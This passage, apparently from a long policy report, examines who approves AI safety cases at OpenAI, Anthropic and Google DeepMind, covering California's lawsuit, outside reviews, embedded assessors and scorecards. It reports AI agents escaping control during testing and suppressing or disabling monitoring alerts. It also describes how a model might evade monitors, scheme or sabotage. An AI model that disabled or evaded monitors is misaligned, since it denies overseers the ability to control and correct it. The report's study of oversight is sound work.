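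The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to the article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

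Both accounts are unsworn, and they differ less than the headlines suggest. They agree that OpenAI has given responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether that arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin thinks no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does.

The Safety Advisory Group relies on reports that other people write. If specialists work inside research teams, they may know the models better and notice problems earlier than a central team would, but they may also be judging their close colleagues' work.

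Misalignment is the subject these specialists are most likely to miss. The spokesperson listed leaders for the three abilities that version 2 tracks, and misalignment isn't one of them. Suppose a model falls just below the High threshold for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Two specialists could each correctly report that it had not crossed a threshold. Yet the model might be able to work out from OpenAI's training code what the monitors look for, and be good enough at hacking to evade them. Somebody has to combine the two findings before the Safety Advisory Group can consider them.

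By OpenAI's account, that person is probably Jain. OpenAI's September guidelines also propose to give the head of safety a veto over training runs, so she would both supervise the people who supply the evidence and judge it. That could make her a very well-informed approver, but it would also leave the group heavily dependent on one executive, who can be replaced. The job was already unsettled, since OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face breach, according to Not For Private Gain.

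Staff have given only fragmentary evidence of what reached the reviewers that summer. Not For Private Gain quotes one OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It also reports a rumour that a technique used in Astra made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. OpenAI later documented that Astra's written reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's. This fits the rumour but doesn't confirm the cause. If the rumour is right, someone chose that trade-off during training, probably long before a release decision, but no named employee has said who, or whether a safety reviewer objected.

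### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It says the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of testing models that OpenAI knew to be dangerous, with too little supervision, in an environment with known kinds of weakness.

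The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. The state says it can't tell how serious the cases are as a whole because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

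The state also cites OpenAI's own findings. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These admissions matter more to misalignment safety cases than most of the suit's rhetoric, because OpenAI's argument from monitoring depends on the monitors staying on. An approver would now need evidence that a model can't switch them off.

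Bonta blames the breach on a culture at OpenAI that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state alleges that the company broke its internal policies and continued its experiments despite signs that its defences were too weak. Much of this fits the known facts, since OpenAI's responders let a suspicious test continue in June, but those facts also fit a smaller failure in which a few responders misread what they saw. To prove that culture was the cause, the state would need records of what managers knew and what they rewarded.

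The complaint's opening account does not identify the policies that OpenAI allegedly broke, and does not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. It also defines the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI", so it does not distinguish the people who ran the tests from the directors responsible for overseeing them. The state makes its factual claims "based on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they believe but do not know firsthand.

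OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News, for *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had found. He said that OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with misaligned activity by its models. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), but OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to.

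The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay civil penalties. IBTimes UK reports a penalty of $2,500 per defendant per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, and the total could then be far larger.

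An order to change OpenAI's practices would matter more. A judge could conceivably require someone's approval before the company runs dangerous tests, which would bind Altman in a way the Preparedness Framework does not. But the remedies reported so far are general, and no court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed. If the case reaches discovery, it may also reveal Safety Advisory Group recommendations that OpenAI has never published.

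### Does the suit enforce the restructuring agreement?

One of the state's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 restructuring agreement, but the state could still use the agreement as evidence for either.

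Bonta negotiated the agreement himself. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he said that the concessions he won ensured that "safety will be prioritized". During the Musk trial, campaigners urged him to revisit the agreement. In a press release, the Economic Security Project asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's structure and its record of keeping its commitments protected against conflicts of interest. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, and cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason.

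A breach of that rule would be difficult to prove. Bonta would have to show what the directors considered when they made a decision, or that they had made one at all, and the breach seems to have resulted from choices by staff far below them. OpenAI can often show that it complied with the more measurable terms. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page highly critical of the company, concedes that Paul Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. It objects that nine of the eleven directors still sit on both boards.

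For a nuisance claim, the state can focus on the danger to the public and needs to prove much less about what happened in the boardroom. This may be the better way to win, but the court could decide the case without finding out whether the Safety and Security Committee knew about the earlier escapes.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Musk and Bonta both sued OpenAI, so lawyers in their cases have no reason to question Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer about a Risk Report or to ask who sits on Google DeepMind's governance function. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI over safety, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Such an inquiry could produce documents, but its existence is not evidence of wrongdoing by Anthropic.

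Representatives of Anthropic and Google testified to the New York City Council on 5 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026), which is based on CNBC's coverage. The article is about SpaceX's failure to appear and reports no testimony from the other companies about who approves a model. Unlike Murati, a company's representative still works for the people whose decisions are in question.

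Public evidence about how Anthropic's officer, board and Trust have used their powers therefore comes mostly from Anthropic, and evidence about Google DeepMind's councils mostly from Google. Fewer people have complained in court about these companies' reviews than about OpenAI's, but that does not show that the reviews work better.

The two formal requests by Kolter's committee became public because Musk sued OpenAI for reasons that had little to do with the committee. Without the trial, the committee would have delayed the same models, but the public might not have heard about it. Anthropic's Trust could have raised equally serious objections in private, or none. The lack of public reports is about as likely in either case, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the Trust.

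A skipped safety review can stay hidden for years. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without review by the joint safety board, and admitted this only in 2024, after a former OpenAI employee had spoken publicly. People who know about a skipped review often still work for the company, hold its shares or owe it a duty of confidentiality. Even if an Anthropic employee reports a breach internally, the company does not have to make it public.

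Google DeepMind employees who want to speak up face a further difficulty, because the company's rules require consent for high-risk internal use from "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. An employee who saw a model go into such use without consent would first have to find out which body should have given it. Murati could describe an attempt to bypass a particular board because OpenAI had one whose job was to review new models.

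## Assessments by outsiders: case reviewers, embedded assessors and scorecards

Outsiders have reviewed misalignment arguments at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and four organisations have agreed to examine OpenAI's models and tests from inside the company. Under all of these arrangements, the company's own approvers can still accept an argument that an outside reviewer finds inadequate. Outsiders can find faults that staff have missed and publish some of them. At OpenAI, at least one outsider can also take a complaint to the board committee that can stop a release.

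### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions so that it could check whether the public version had lost anything readers needed. METR could test the report's reasoning, but it had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith, and its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

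METR again saw an unredacted text when it reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6, and this time Anthropic revised the report during the review. METR wrote separate reviews of the version dated 11 February and the revision Anthropic sent on 3 March, with an appendix explaining how the two reviews differ. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

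Writing two reviews is a good habit, because readers can see which criticisms the company answered. METR published its review on 12 March, about a month after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so it could hardly have affected the launch.

METR disagreed more sharply with the section on automated research in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey, and METR cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also objects that Anthropic's argument leaves out how much AI could speed up research before it automates research completely. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while people still did part of the work, new models would arrive sooner and the people who approve safety cases would have less time for each one.

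That review came out on 8 May and covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier, so the review did not cover the company's most capable model at the time.

METR has also tested Anthropic's safeguards directly. It reports that in March 2026 one of its staff finished three weeks of attacks on part of the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. When a safety case depends on monitoring, a test like this is worth more than another careful reading of the case, because the tester doesn't have to rely on the company's claim that the monitors work.

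### What a review of Google DeepMind's case found

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues had much less information in April 2026, when they reviewed Google DeepMind's public argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on published documents. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

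The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method from the engineering of safety-critical systems. With this method, reviewers break a case into claims, the arguments that connect the claims, and the underlying evidence. They then check every step for "defeaters", which are reasons the step might fail. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. If a defeater remains, somebody has to assess, explain and accept the resulting risk.

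Reviewers also build counter-cases, structured arguments that the system is not safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers work out how the system might cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that the list does not steer them. The method still requires judgement. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied it to an argument about cyber misuse and found that confidence was hard to express as a number.

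The team's most interesting concern is about the logic of the case. Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm, namely stealth at the level of the best humans and at least basic awareness of its own situation. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. If *H* is "the model can cause severe harm", *S* is "it has the stealth" and *A* is "it has the awareness", the argument runs:

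*H* → (*S* and *A*)
not *S*, or not *A*
Therefore, not *H*

The inference is valid, but the tests support only the second line. The first line is a theory about how harm happens. If it is wrong, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous.

Google DeepMind defended the theory by comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers looked for people who had caused great harm under ordinary oversight without any special stealth. In two incidents, access to a privileged system and a failure of routine checks were enough. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm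 Knight Capital deployed bad code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

Google DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so whether these examples refute the theory depends on the definition used. The reviewers chose their own, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. CrowdStrike's update meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's losses were less than half of it. Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as something that significantly harms humanity, and by that standard it could dismiss the CrowdStrike example too.

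The company could also reply that both examples were accidents, whereas a scheming model would be pursuing a particular result and would have to hide its purpose. But a harmful change that looks like an ordinary mistake needs very little hiding. The reviewers are more persuasive, because the developer has the burden of proof and Google DeepMind supported a crucial premise with an analogy when it needed worked examples of how its oversight would stop an attack.

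The reviewers lacked information that any approver would want. They didn't know which teams would use the model, what oversight those teams would have, or whether the case covered the model alone or the model with tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Google DeepMind had listed some defeaters but did not explain why the residual risk from them was acceptable.

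They also could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a deployment or whether it was only research, and they judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If it was research, some of their complaints are about things it was not meant to provide, and Google DeepMind deserves credit for publishing enough to criticise. Their verdict on the evidence should still worry an approver, because they found that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked stealth capabilities in real use.

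### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can look at training, monitoring and internal use.

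OpenAI tried a version of this from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study its internal monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not independently disclose anything it redacted.

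In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced the first four agreements on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may talk to |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
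| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It may not publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw written reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and "safety case documentation", so they should see at least some of the material that OpenAI's approvers rely on. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to agree. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

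Apollo Research is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months to assess AI safety. OpenAI may withhold information from them if sharing it is technically infeasible, would risk security or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

The limits on whom assessors can talk to are more troubling. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied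 that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessment, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

An engineer who doubts a safety case therefore has no private way to tell these assessors. Some may be reluctant to tell them anyway. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but colleagues who want to help an assessor will have noticed them. All three researchers see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise, though they have reason to be angry with OpenAI.

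### Conflicts, disputes and publication

The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. METR says it also takes no payment for risk assessments but does accept access and computing tokens from the companies it assesses. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined; thezvi thinks the new arrangement looks much like contract work.

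Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a normal precaution for a company with secrets, but it also lets OpenAI reject individual assessors.

If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes first to Transluce's contact at the company and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that fails, Transluce can take its concerns directly to the committee. Transluce will also give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. That is the most valuable term in the agreement, because the committee can halt a release and otherwise seems to depend on the company's own staff for technical advice. It would also make it harder for executives to play down a bad finding.

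The public will get less information, because OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential material, including evidence for their conclusions. Both may explain how the redactions affected those conclusions. Apollo may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than the ones METR accepted in June for its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post describing the results, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

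Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry would not let OpenAI decide so much of its scope or give each assessor different terms. Mother Jones discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but its description of the limits mostly matches what the assessors themselves have published. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and calls the projects worthwhile, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The four teams could therefore work inside OpenAI for months without finding out whether Altman had overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

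OpenAI never presented the assessors as approvers. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about safety. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September would give a company time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public.

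### Anthropic and Google on the same promise

Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access before OpenAI did. The best precedent for such work at Anthropic is METR's three weeks of attacks on the company's monitoring, but these took place six months before the pledge, and one tester covered only part of the system. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewers for the more formal reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, which gives Anthropic one structural advantage over OpenAI, which chose its own assessors.

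Google accepted the principle of an external auditor when it signed the White House accord. METR also lists Google DeepMind, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, among the companies it has piloted frontier risk assessments with. In the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies then approved which private details could appear in the public report.

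METR designed these assessments to recur at intervals and to cover a whole company, not a particular release. A company can't avoid one by keeping a model internal, which is an advantage for assessing misalignment risk. But the company can launch a model without waiting for the next assessment.

### What the scorecards measure

Two organisations grade the companies from further away. The Future of Life Institute gives them letter grades in several areas, including governance and accountability. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also took part in the review of Google DeepMind's case, scores their risk management in percentages. Under governance, it looks at who makes decisions, who can advise on or challenge them, and how the company handles audit, board oversight, safety culture and transparency.

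In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 per cent overall, OpenAI 33 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. In the same month the Future of Life Institute graded them C+, C and C− respectively. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the safety frameworks behind those scores, so the scores are a poor guide to who approves a safety case now. In July 2026 the institute still criticised several companies' frameworks for unclear decision authority.

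Both scorecards rely mostly on documents that the companies publish, so a company can raise its score by describing a good procedure, whether or not its executives follow it. Google DeepMind would lose marks for not naming its governance function even if the people on it were willing to challenge executives. The Future of Life Institute partly makes up for this by surveying the companies, but the companies write their own answers. In replies published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that government institutes and private laboratories had tested early and near-final versions of its o3 model. That answer doesn't show whether OpenAI took the testers' findings into account.

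### The Nimrod safety case

British military aviation had safety cases and independent safety advisers long before AI companies did, and one of its failures shows that hiring an outsider can achieve nothing. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before.

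Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for the government and, in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had written it for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Everyone involved tended to assume that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

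BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004, although it had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. The project team did not discover this and signed the work off. QinetiQ could have caught the problem, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the key meeting and supported the sign-off without reading BAE Systems' reports.

In 2004, the Nimrod's long record of safe flights was real evidence, but it also made people less curious about what they had missed. A good record for the previous model can have the same effects in an AI safety case. Unlike the Nimrod's adviser, METR has no formal role in the sign-off at Anthropic, but it has done far more scrutiny than the adviser did. It read the reports and published its disagreements with parts of them.

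Haddon-Cave recommended a stronger, independent airworthiness authority, and in 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate and inspect military flying. It is part of the ministry but separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. AI developers have no similar body. Their assessors come from outside the company, which is better for independence, but they do assessments only when the company invites them.

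### Should an outsider have to consent?

The argument for giving an outsider a veto is that the approvers have a stake in the launch. Outside testers have found new weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a fresh reader has plenty to catch. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if nobody has to act on the findings.

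Some people in the industry reply that no outside organisation yet has the expertise. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach gives this view some support. Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. More time and staff would have helped, but few people could do this work, and the companies compete to hire them.

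The objection is stronger against an outsider who has to vouch for a model than against one who can only block it. METR's single tester showed that part of Anthropic's monitoring could fail, which is enough to justify delay. The tester would have had to rule out every other failure to declare the monitoring sound. Assessors would have less to prove if they could veto a model only by pointing to a specific fault, but that rule would also let through dangers that nobody had found.

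The companies' second worry is that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, as CNA notes, citing Reuters. METR and Redwood dealt with this by working under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Someone who approves a safety case has to see the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. The need for secrecy is therefore a much stronger reason to restrict what assessors publish than to deny them a vote.

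Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, and they acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker. But six people working one day a week for three months put in about 78 working days, and the same six could do that work in 13 working days if they worked full time. OpenAI released Astra almost four weeks after announcing that it might have reached the Critical level. That would have been enough time for one full round if the reviewers had received the documents at the start, but not for several rounds of objection and reply.

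A veto would also make the choice of assessor far more important. A company that picks its own assessor has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one, and an assessor that depends on the company for access has an incentive to be lenient. Someone else would have to appoint the assessor, perhaps a regulator or a body like Anthropic's Trust.

OpenAI could give outside assessors more influence over releases without giving them a veto. Transluce already has to send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If OpenAI also agreed not to release a model until the committee had read an outside report on the model's safety case, the directors on the committee would know about the assessor's objections while they could still stop the launch.
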